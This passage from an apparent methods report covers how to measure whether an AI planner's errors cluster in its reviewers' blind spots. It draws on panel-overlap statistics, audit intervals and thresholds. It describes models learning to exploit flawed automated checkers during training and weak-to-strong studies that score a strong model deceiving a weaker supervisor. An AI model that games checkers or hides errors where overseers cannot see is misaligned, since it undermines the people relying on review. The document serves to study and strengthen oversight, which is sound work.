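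But this was short training on short tasks, and Zhang points out that studies which follow exploitation over training often find that it grows. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used deliberately flawed checkers, some of which accepted any number close enough to the right answer. Training could raise the share of wrong answers these checkers accepted to nearly 100%. The researchers then halved the range of wrong answers a checker accepted and put it all on one side of the right answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers before training than the original did, but the models trained with it did worse. The miss rate before training was therefore a poor guide to the damage done by training.

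Each gap in Zhang's tests let through particular wrong programs on a particular task. The numerical checkers had a simple weakness that applied to every question, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere. This may explain why the results differ, though the experiments also used different models and tasks. If it does, the company should worry more about a blind spot that follows a simple rule, such as engineers never opening the replica, than about occasional oversights in unrelated plans.

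Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors simply because the model they check gets better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checkers, cites a checker that works without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Most measurements in this field come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how much of such a drop would come from training against the checker.

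### Measures based on a weaker model's confidence

Researchers also study supervision by having a weak AI model train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more knowledgeable than they are. Two groups have proposed measures of the extent to which the strong model's errors fall in areas the weak model can't judge.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, published in 2025, gave models pairs of responses and asked which one was less harmful. The weak model labelled examples, and the strong model learned from the labels. The researchers then repeated the training with a conflicting goal, such as being helpful, and looked at the cases the strong model now got wrong but had got right without the conflict. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors in cases that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't:

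DS = |{x : s₀(x) ≥ 0.5, s₁(x) < 0.5, S(x) ≥ T > W(x)}| / |{x : s₀(x) ≥ 0.5, s₁(x) < 0.5}|

The symbols s₀, s₁, S and W each stand for a model's confidence in the correct choice for case x. The strong model has confidence s₀ after training without the conflicting goal and s₁ after training with it. S and W are the confidence of a strong and a weak model trained on correct labels. The bars count cases. A model "knows" a case if its confidence is at least T, which the researchers set to 0.75.

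In the first set of experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Training the strong model through a model of intermediate ability lowered the score somewhat, but keeping only the labels that the weak model got right with high confidence didn't help.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, which seems too strict. Suppose the strong model gets 800 cases right without the conflict, including 240 that the weak model doesn't know. If the conflicting goal made it fail on 100 of the 800 at random, about 30 would be among those 240, giving a score of 0.3. A score of 0.5 would be about 1.7 times that baseline. The researchers made a similar comparison and found that the score rose faster than the share of cases only the strong model knew, which is better evidence of clustering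 than the score alone.

It isn't evidence of intent, though. On cases the weak model doesn't know, its labels are less confident or more often wrong, so they train the strong model less reliably to make the right choice. A conflicting goal could therefore most easily change the strong model's choices on those cases, even if the strong model knows nothing about what its supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues raise a similar problem with a version of their score that needs no conflicting goal, writing that they can't fully separate active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

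Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, proposed a measure in April 2026 that needs only one trained pair of models. It is the share of the strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is unsure:

d = |{x : s(x) < 0.5 − τ, |w(x) − 0.5| < τ}| / |{x : s(x) < 0.5}|

Here s and w are the strong and weak models' confidence in the response that people preferred. With τ at 0.25, an error counts if s is below 0.25 and w is between 0.25 and 0.75. Across four ways of training the models and two datasets, the measure ranged from 0.002 to 0.457.

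Osooli and colleagues then looked for statistics that rise and fall with this measure. The variance of the strong model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.929 with it (1 would mean that both put the eight results in the same order), and 0.893 without the most extreme result. The covariance between the strong and weak models' scores had a correlation of only 0.595, which could easily be chance with eight results. One of the two data sets contained a clear exception to the pattern for variance. The training method with the highest variance produced a d of 0.073, while another method, with lower variance and covariance, produced 0.162.

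Some of the correlation with variance probably follows from how d is defined. A model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 has low variance and can't make an error with confidence below 0.25, so its d must be zero. Osooli and colleagues measured covariance as how far two models' scores move together, which can happen because both models are right. Their weaker result for covariance therefore doesn't count against using the covariance between a planner's errors and its reviewers' misses.

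Both groups describe a blind spot as a place where the weak model is unsure or lacks knowledge, and both measures leave out errors that the two models confidently share. Osooli and colleagues deliberately exclude these errors by requiring the weak model to be unsure. Yang and colleagues' formula can count cases in which the weak model is confidently wrong, but only if the strong model got them right before the conflicting goal was added. If the strong model had already learned the weak model's mistake, the formula doesn't count it.

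The index error is of the shared kind, since the engineers approved the deletion without hesitation. They noted doubts about only 30 of the 460 flawed plans they approved in a year, so a measure based on doubt would have left out the other 430. Reviewers who have doubts can also ask for help, which confident reviewers have no reason to do. For a planner, it is better to define blind spots by what the reviewers miss and to record their confidence as extra information.

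### When scrutiny suddenly increases

Outside AI, a corporate scandal quickly changed what a large group of reviewers could see. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron came to light in late 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, which all had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors all had strong reasons to look for old problems.

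Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and compared how often they came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies:

detection rate in normal times = rate of revealed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

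The formula depends on the assumptions that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and that the new scrutiny revealed every fraud at the former clients. Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounts from 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients weren't significantly worse on any of them. The best estimate of the normal detection rate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That means about two thirds of frauds normally went undetected, or more if the new scrutiny missed some.

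A company can create the same situation with old plans. Suppose it picks 5,000 of last year's tasks at random and has the engineers review B's plans for them again, with the replica's statistics but without the old verdicts. They find 360 errors, compared with 270 in the ordinary review, so the formula gives an ordinary detection rate of 75%. But B made 500 errors, so the true rate is 54%. The estimate is too high because the engineers still miss most of the omitted jobs in the second review. As with corporate fraud, the estimate is an upper limit, and a more thorough second review would lower it.

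Nobody at the companies could have planned for Andersen's collapse, and Dyck and colleagues excluded frauds that began afterwards. Their comparison therefore shows what extra scrutiny reveals, but not how people respond to it. It also doesn't establish intent, which legal fraud requires. The companies had settled the cases out of court, so Dyck and colleagues could speak only of alleged fraud.

A second review of plans B has already written can't show whether B's errors depend on what the engineers see, because those plans can't change in response. Testing this requires an experiment that changes what the engineers see before B writes its plans.

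## When there are several reviewers or the reviewers are AI models

So far the company's two engineers have counted as one reviewer. Now suppose the company considers adding a third engineer or an AI model as a reviewer. The new reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first two engineers miss, because they would reject the other flawed plans anyway.

Take two reviewers who each miss 30% of a planner's errors, either of whom can stop a plan. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. More generally,

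P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. This is the covariance formula again, with a second reviewer in place of the planner. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The second reviewer then catches only 35% of the errors that the first one misses, instead of 70%.

### Measuring what a whole panel misses

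If one objection is enough to stop a plan, a panel's blind spot consists of the errors that all its members miss. If the majority decides, the blind spot also includes errors that only a minority catches.

To measure how often a panel of reviewers misses an error, the evaluator collects plans with known errors and has every reviewer judge every plan separately. The evaluator records the results in a table with a row for each error, a column for each reviewer and a mark for each catch. The panel's miss rate is the share of rows with no marks. The evaluator can also calculate the miss rate of any smaller panel of the same reviewers, without more reviews, by ignoring the other reviewers' columns.

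Suppose the evaluator does this with 100 of planner B's errors, 46 of which the engineers miss, and two candidates for the third place:

| | AI reviewer | Replication specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Catches among the 54 errors the engineers catch | 50 | 12 |
| Catches among the 46 errors the engineers miss | 6 | 18 |
| Catches in total | 56 | 30 |
| Errors the panel of three would miss | 40 | 28 |

The AI reviewer catches nearly twice as many errors as the specialist, but it is the worse choice because the engineers already catch most of the errors it catches.

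Planted errors could have hidden this. Suppose the engineers miss 22 of 100 reference errors and the AI reviewer catches 11 of those. Judging by the reference errors, adding the AI reviewer would halve the number of undetected errors, but it reduces the number of B's own undetected errors only from 46 to 40. The panel's clustering ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.6, even though fewer errors get through.

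*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports results of this kind for four AI models that had to spot fake evidence. The test set contained 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, and 1,200 imitations from six image generators.

| Models that caught the fake | Share of fakes | Share if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
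| None | 38.8% | 9.9% |
| One | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| Two | 15.6% | 36.4% |
| Three | 8.3% | 19.0% |
| All four | 27.4% | 3.7% |

The panel missed 39% of the fakes and the best model alone missed 42%, so the other three hardly helped. Much of the overlap arose because some generators' pictures fooled nearly every model, while others' fooled almost none. If the models had been independent within each generator's pictures, all four would have missed about 29% of the fakes, given their catch rates. Shared difficulty therefore accounts for most of the gap between 10% and 39%. The panel's miss rate would change with a different mix of generators, as it would for plans with a different mix of errors.

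Tan and colleagues also showed the pictures to 136 people without forensic training. The correlation between which pictures any two models judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. This lower correlation is encouraging for a panel of people and models, but the figures combine real and fake pictures, so they don't measure overlap in misses alone. Also, fewer than two people on average judged each fake, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation.

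### Planner and reviewer from one model family

An AI reviewer may share blind spots with an AI planner as well as with other reviewers. Goel and colleagues proposed CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

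CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

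Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits a planner and its reviewer, because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake will probably approve it, while one that would have made a different mistake may notice that something is wrong. CAPA also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as opposites.

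Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

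The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and shows only a correlation, since nobody made a model less similar to its judge and checked whether its scores changed.

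In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark other models, the scores were too high for models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company. Scores were too low for stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the marker was mistaken. A company whose planner is stronger than its AI reviewer should therefore expect false alarms as well as misses.

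*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on planners and reviewers from one family. In the study, open-weight models solved problems and checked their own and one another's solutions. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions written by itself or other models in its family. It accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families. Checking improved results most when the models came from different families and least when a model checked its own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason already check themselves while solving, so a second check finds little. These models are much weaker than today's best, so the size of the effect may differ now.

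A company can test for a family effect with two planners and two AI reviewers, one of each from family F and one of each from family G. These miss rates are invented:

| | Errors by planner F | Errors by planner G |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer F misses | 50% | 30% |
| Reviewer G misses | 40% | 36% |

Planner F's errors are harder for both reviewers, so the 50% miss rate alone doesn't show a family effect. The evaluator can multiply the two same-family miss rates and divide by the product of the other two: (50% × 36%) / (30% × 40%) = 1.5. The result would be 1 if the miss rates depended only on the general difficulty of each planner's errors and the general skill of each reviewer.

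### How much reviewers and models overlap

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in 1986 with programs written by people. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 tests before the experiment, but the versions still often failed on the same inputs. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry.

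In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and 23 models. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap because one poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected coincidences. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 coincidences, compared with fewer than 3 expected.

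Many of the programs shared one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will also contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the two programs used different languages and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

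Voting still helped: the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though the worst group failed 419 times. A vote could remove a mistake that only one program made, but not one that two of the three shared. Writing programs is different from reviewing plans, so these numbers don't predict how often AI reviewers would miss the same errors in plans. The results do show that a difficult passage in a specification can mislead models from several companies in the same way.

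AI judges from different companies often make errors on the same items too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that each err 8% of the time would err together in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%. Overall, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from the same provider.

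This result is compatible with Lu's because the two studies address different questions. Lu and colleagues tested whether a checker is worse at judging work from its own model family, while Hossain and colleagues tested whether several judges make the same mistakes about other models' work. Changing the reviewer's provider could help with the first problem and do little for the second.

Researchers often summarise such overlap as an effective number of votes:

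effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority.

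To know its panel's miss rate, a company needs the share of errors that every member misses. It can't work this out from the effective number of votes, which describes how much the average verdict varies by chance. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question.

The overlap was smaller in a test of AI reviewers of scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in papers as Litvak had done, then compared which ones each system caught. For 177 errors in astrophysics papers, the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The team's own system, Skepthical, caught 71% of the errors, and the coding agent Claude Code, with detailed instructions, caught 61%. The correlation between these two was 0.27, which implies that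 about 17% of the errors were missed by both. With the same catch rates, independent reviewers would have shared only about 11%.

The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04 for citation errors and for numerical errors, although both systems relied partly on the same Claude model. What they did with the papers may matter more than which model they used. Skepthical had to read the cited papers, while Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. Likewise, the company may gain more from showing one reviewer the replica's statistics than from buying a second model that sees only the main server. But each correlation comes from just 45 errors, so the true value could easily be 0.3.

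### When a mixed panel is worth having

A mixed panel may help because different reviewers may catch different errors, whereas repeating the same review often adds little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, and one review by that model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because Song couldn't confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were genuine model output, and excluded one batch for that reason.

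Low overlap is of little use if the added reviewer rarely catches anything. In Zubeldia's test, two small models specially trained to review papers caught less than 3% of the planted errors. Adding either one would have lowered a panel's miss rate by less than 3 percentage points, even if nobody else had found the errors it caught. Skepthical and Claude Code caught 47% and 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. Their catches were almost independent, but together they still missed about 40% of the errors.

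Weak reviewers can also make a majority vote less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 1.4. But the larger panel's majority vote was right less often, 91.5% of the time compared with 93.3% for the three models.

A reviewer who can change the work may introduce errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program and another could correct it without running it. Claude's review raised the share of OpenAI Codex's programs that worked from 72% to 90%, but Codex's review lowered the share of Claude's programs that worked from 91% to 83%. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a plan can't introduce errors into it, but can still reject a sound one.

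False alarms accumulate when any reviewer can stop a plan. If three reviewers each reject 5% of sound plans independently, together they reject about 14%. In Tan's experiment, people and the majority of the models were both wrong on only 15.2% of the pictures. But people called 36% of the real photographs fake, so a panel that rejected every picture either side doubted would have rejected many real ones.

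Majority voting reduces false alarms, but it also loses much of the benefit of a mixed panel. The replication specialist catches 18 errors that both engineers miss, and the engineers would outvote the specialist on all 18. A better rule lets any reviewer pause a plan, then requires that reviewer to demonstrate the error on a copy of the system.

Reviewers also lose independence when they see one another's verdicts. Suppose the second of two reviewers copies the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each still misses 30% of errors, but the share that both miss rises from 9% to 19.5% (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9%). This is the same increase that a correlation of 0.5 would produce. The evaluator can't detect it from the individual miss rates, which haven't changed.

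Direct evidence about AI reviewers is limited. Song mentions a pilot in which later AI reviewers could see earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. Recchia's experiment suggests that people are vulnerable to this too, since they became more confident in an AI's answer after trying to check it. The company can easily avoid the problem by having reviewers record their verdicts separately before they discuss a plan, as the held-out experts do. The evaluator then uses the first verdicts to measure overlap and the final decision to measure what the panel lets through.

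## Combining the estimates, judging uncertainty and deciding

Suppose the company tries a new planner, E, on 2,000 tasks. Each task gets one plan, and no plan has more than one error. The engineers reject 160 plans, all of which contain errors, and approve 1,840. Held-out experts examine a random 400 of the approved plans and find errors in 16. Over the same period, the evaluator plants 200 errors from a catalogue fixed beforehand, and the engineers miss 30 of them.

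undetected errors = 1,840 × 16/400 = 73.6, or about 74

miss rate on E's errors = 73.6 / (160 + 73.6) = 31.5%

miss rate on planted errors = 30/200 = 15%

clustering ratio = 31.5% / 15% = 2.1

The engineers seem to miss E's errors about twice as often as they miss the planted ones. But another random sample of 400 plans could easily have contained 11 errors or 21, so the company also needs to know how much the ratio could have differed by chance.

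### The interval

The interval is easiest to calculate on the log scale, where the ratio of the two miss rates becomes a difference between their logarithms. The miss rates come from separate samples, so the variances of their logarithms add. For a share p observed in a sample of n, *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) and similar guides use (1 − p)/(n × p) as the variance of the logarithm. The 2022 paper also notes that working with logarithms often gives better intervals when samples are small and events are rare.

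The variance is 0.85/30 = 0.0283 for the planted errors and 0.96/16 = 0.0600 for the 16 errors in 400 approved plans. The number of rejected plans would also vary between batches of tasks, which adds about 1/160 = 0.0063.

One adjustment remains. Undetected errors count in both the top and the bottom of E's miss rate, so if they rise by 10%, the miss rate rises by only about 7%. The exact factor is the share of errors that the engineers caught, 0.685, and it enters the variance squared:

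variance for E's miss rate = 0.685² × (0.0600 + 0.0063) = 0.0311

variance for the ratio = 0.0311 + 0.0283 = 0.0594

standard error = √0.0594 = 0.244

The natural logarithm of 2.1 is 0.742, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.742 − 1.96 × 0.244 = 0.264 to 0.742 + 1.96 × 0.244 = 1.220. Exponentiating both ends gives a clustering ratio between 1.3 and 3.4. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a ratio above 1, but the clustering could be mild or severe.

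With a sample of 400, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points for the share of approved plans with an error, but the miss rate could be anywhere from 22% to 45%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains about the same confusion between margins of error among companies that sell software for finding relevant documents in lawsuits. They quote a margin of error for the sample and imply that it also applies to recall, which is the share of relevant documents that the search found, or one minus the miss rate.

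*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested nine ways of calculating an interval for recall. In simulations of large legal searches, the method then in use produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 evaluation, it gave an upper limit of 107%. Webber recommends simulating many plausible values for the number of relevant documents found and the number missed, calculating recall for each pair, and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 16 errors in the experts' sample, simulation and the log formula give nearly the same interval, but with three or four, the company should simulate.

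The formula also assumes that the 200 planted errors are independent. Suppose they are 40 flaws, each planted in five plans, and the correlation between the results for copies of the same flaw is 0.3. The formula for effective votes on a panel then gives an effective sample size of 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 91, and the interval widens to 1.2–3.8. E's own 16 errors need the same correction if several of them have the same underlying cause.

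### Changing the assumptions

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover mistakes by the experts or a badly chosen reference set, which can move the ratio just as far:

| Assumption | Undetected errors | Miss rate on E's errors | Clustering ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 74 | 31.5% | 2.1 |
| Experts catch 80% of the errors in approved plans | 92 | 36.5% | 2.4 |
| Experts catch 50% | 147 | 47.9% | 3.2 |
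| Experts catch 80% and report errors in 1% of sound plans | 70 | 30.4% | 2.0 |
| Reviewers would miss 25% of a fair reference set | 74 | 31.5% | 1.3 |

If the experts catch only 80% of the errors in the plans they examine, the estimated number of errors rises from the 16 they found to 20, and the ratio rises to about 2.4. But a false alarm rate of just 1% cancels that correction, because nearly all the plans they examine are sound and any of these could be wrongly flagged.

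The company has to estimate these two rates by testing the experts, which adds sampling error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this error. Suppose the experts caught 40 of 50 planted errors and wrongly reported 2 of 200 sound plans. The ratio is 2.0, and the interval widens to roughly 1.1–3.9. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate contributes ten times as much to the variance of the estimated share of flawed plans as uncertainty about the catch rate. The company should therefore test its experts on many more sound plans than flawed ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot with equal numbers of each, then choosing the mix that would narrow the interval most.

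Correction formulas of this kind cannot make up for a poor judge. The correction divides by the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when that difference is small.

The choice of planted errors matters at least as much. If they were easier to spot than a fair reference set, the true ratio is lower than 2.1. The engineers missed 15% of the planted errors. If they would miss only about 20% of a fair set, the interval would reach down to 1, and if they would miss 31.5%, the estimate itself would be 1. An evaluator who doubts the catalogue should report these figures so that readers can see how much easier the planted errors would have to be to explain the result.

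Another useful check is to count how many verdicts would have to change to remove the effect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this for comparisons between AI systems. In one comparison, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference, and in another it would have taken 50. In E's audit, the ratio would fall to about 1 if ten of the 16 errors were false alarms, and its lower limit would fall just below 1 if only four were. It is worth having a second expert go over those 16 plans before anyone acts on the result.

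### When the experts find no errors

Suppose instead that the experts had examined the 400 approved plans and found nothing wrong. The estimated miss rate and the ratio would both be zero. Neither figure would be believable, and the log formula wouldn't work because zero has no logarithm.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a simple rule for this situation. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the probability at which the event would have a 5% chance of not happening in any of the n cases. For 400 plans, both give about 0.75%, or 14 undetected errors among the 1,840 approved plans. E's miss rate would then be at most 14/174, or about 8%, and the clustering ratio at most about 0.5.

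That would be good news, but the conclusion depends on the sample size. If the experts had examined 40 plans and found nothing, the limit would be 7.5%, which allows 138 undetected errors, a miss rate of 46% and a ratio of 3.1. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to use small samples, since the fewer documents they check, the less likely they are to find one they missed.

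The upper limit on the ratio also depends on what share of errors the experts catch. If they catch only half, finding none in 400 plans is about as informative as a perfect expert finding none in 200, so the ratio could be as high as 1.

These ratios don't account for uncertainty in the 15% miss rate on planted errors. An evaluator can include it by simulating both miss rates together. This is better than dividing the highest plausible miss rate for E by the lowest plausible one for the planted errors, about 11%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining two pessimistic limits like this makes the result more cautious than the stated 95%.

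A zero may also mean that the check doesn't register errors at all. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Correcting for the gate's miss rate couldn't recover the true number of defects, because the gate had flagged none. A company that gets a zero should slip a few known errors into the experts' sample and check that they come back marked as errors.

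### How large an audit has to be

An evaluator can choose an audit's sample sizes by deciding how narrow the interval should be. *Introduction to Precisely* (Barrett, 2021) describes software that does this for ratios, measuring the interval's width as the upper limit divided by the lower one. For E, that is 3.4/1.3, or about 2.6. The experts' sample and the planted errors contribute almost equally to the variance, so enlarging only one is inefficient. Doubling both, to 800 approved plans and 400 planted errors, would narrow the interval to about 1.5–3.0, a ratio of about 2.

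Showing that a planner's errors don't cluster takes more data. Barrett's software can also find the sample size needed for a good chance that the upper limit on the ratio falls below some level of concern. Suppose the reviewers miss 15% of both the planner's errors and the reference errors, so the true ratio is 1. For a 90% chance that the upper limit falls below 2, the evaluator needs about 250 errors of each kind. This rises to about 725 of each for a limit below 1.5 and about 3,600 of each for a limit below 1.2. These figures assume that the evaluator knows all the planner's errors in the set, as with seeded tasks. Finding them by sampling approved plans takes more work.

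The paired-error audit that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals has the same difficulty. Evaluators score an unaided clinician and the AI model on the same cases, then sort the cases into four groups. In the worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% (shared success) | 6.0% (model-only error) |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% (clinician-only error) | 1.5% (shared error) |

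The clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. Both are actually wrong on 1.5% (interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, or 0.86% of cases here. This model fails because the whole interval lies above that limit.

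But Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a model with perfectly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. These figures are consistent with a rule that the whole 95% interval must lie below the limit of 1.2. In an audit of 1,000 cases, that rule allows at most two shared errors, although seven would be expected if the errors were independent. Most of these audits would be inconclusive, and Amoei and colleagues say the hospital must then examine more cases or restrict where it uses the model. Few hospitals can have experts settle 20,000 diagnoses, so the limit looks too strict to be practical for a single site.

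This audit compares two parties that solve the same case, whereas the engineers check E's work. An engineer who would have forgotten the billing job may still notice that E deleted the wrong index, even though a paired audit would count both as wrong on that task. A clinician who is right alone may also accept the model's mistake. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who received wrong advice from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI, so they recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model. The paired audit is still useful before a company has a review process to test, and it shows which tasks people could do better by themselves.

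### Setting thresholds in advance

Before it has any results, the company should decide which ones would change its behaviour. Otherwise managers can interpret the results to fit their opinion of E, for example by arguing that 2.1 is tolerable or that 1.3 is alarming.

The most important threshold is the one for undetected errors, because a ratio of 2.1 is compatible with 37 of them per 1,000 tasks or with one per 10,000. Suppose the company had decided to restrict E if there were more than 20 per 1,000. The audit found 37, with an interval of about 23 to 59, so the company restricts E. If the threshold had been 40, the interval would have included it and the audit would have been inconclusive. The company would then have to pay for a larger sample or let E do less until it had one.

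The company can use a separate threshold for the clustering ratio to decide whether it needs to change its review. E's lower limit of 1.3 is enough to justify the work if the threshold is 1.2, but not if it is 1.5.

For severe harm, such as losing customers' data, the burden of proof should be reversed. The company might keep using E for routine changes unless the lower limit is above the threshold, but let it work on backups only if the upper limit is below a much stricter threshold. Amoei and colleagues likewise want a tighter ceiling for cases that could do serious harm. They note that if such an outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten of them.

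As a ceiling gets stricter, it quickly becomes impossible to prove by sampling. To show that fewer than one approved plan in 1,000 would destroy data, the experts would have to examine about 3,000 and find none that would. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. If only 60 of the 1,840 approved plans touch backups, examining all 60 before anyone carries them out is much less work for the experts.

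A company that audits often should also count its inconclusive results. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) points out that a 95% interval limits wrong conclusions to 5% of all audits, not 5% of the conclusive ones. If only 20 of 100 audits are conclusive and five of those are wrong, a quarter of the company's conclusions are wrong.

### What to change when errors cluster

The company can change the reviewers, their tools or the tasks it gives the planner. The right choice depends on why the errors get through, so somebody has to read the 16 plans.

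Reviewers sometimes notice a problem but have no suitable place to record it. In the food-ordering system, an AI judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming orders or with the contents of the cart. The judge's form had no category for such problems, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as "brand voice" faults. The gate meant to stop bad versions also did not use the scores. A better judge would not have helped there. An engineer who writes "odd, but fine" next to an index deletion may likewise need a form with a box for unresolved doubts, and a rule that somebody looks into them.

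More often the reviewers lacked the evidence. A tool can supply it, but only for the errors the tool can reveal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme, where the AI could detect only some kinds of error. When its detection rate for those errors rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target for payment errors rose from 17 to 21. With ordinary review of unflagged cases as well, the number rose from 25 to 27.

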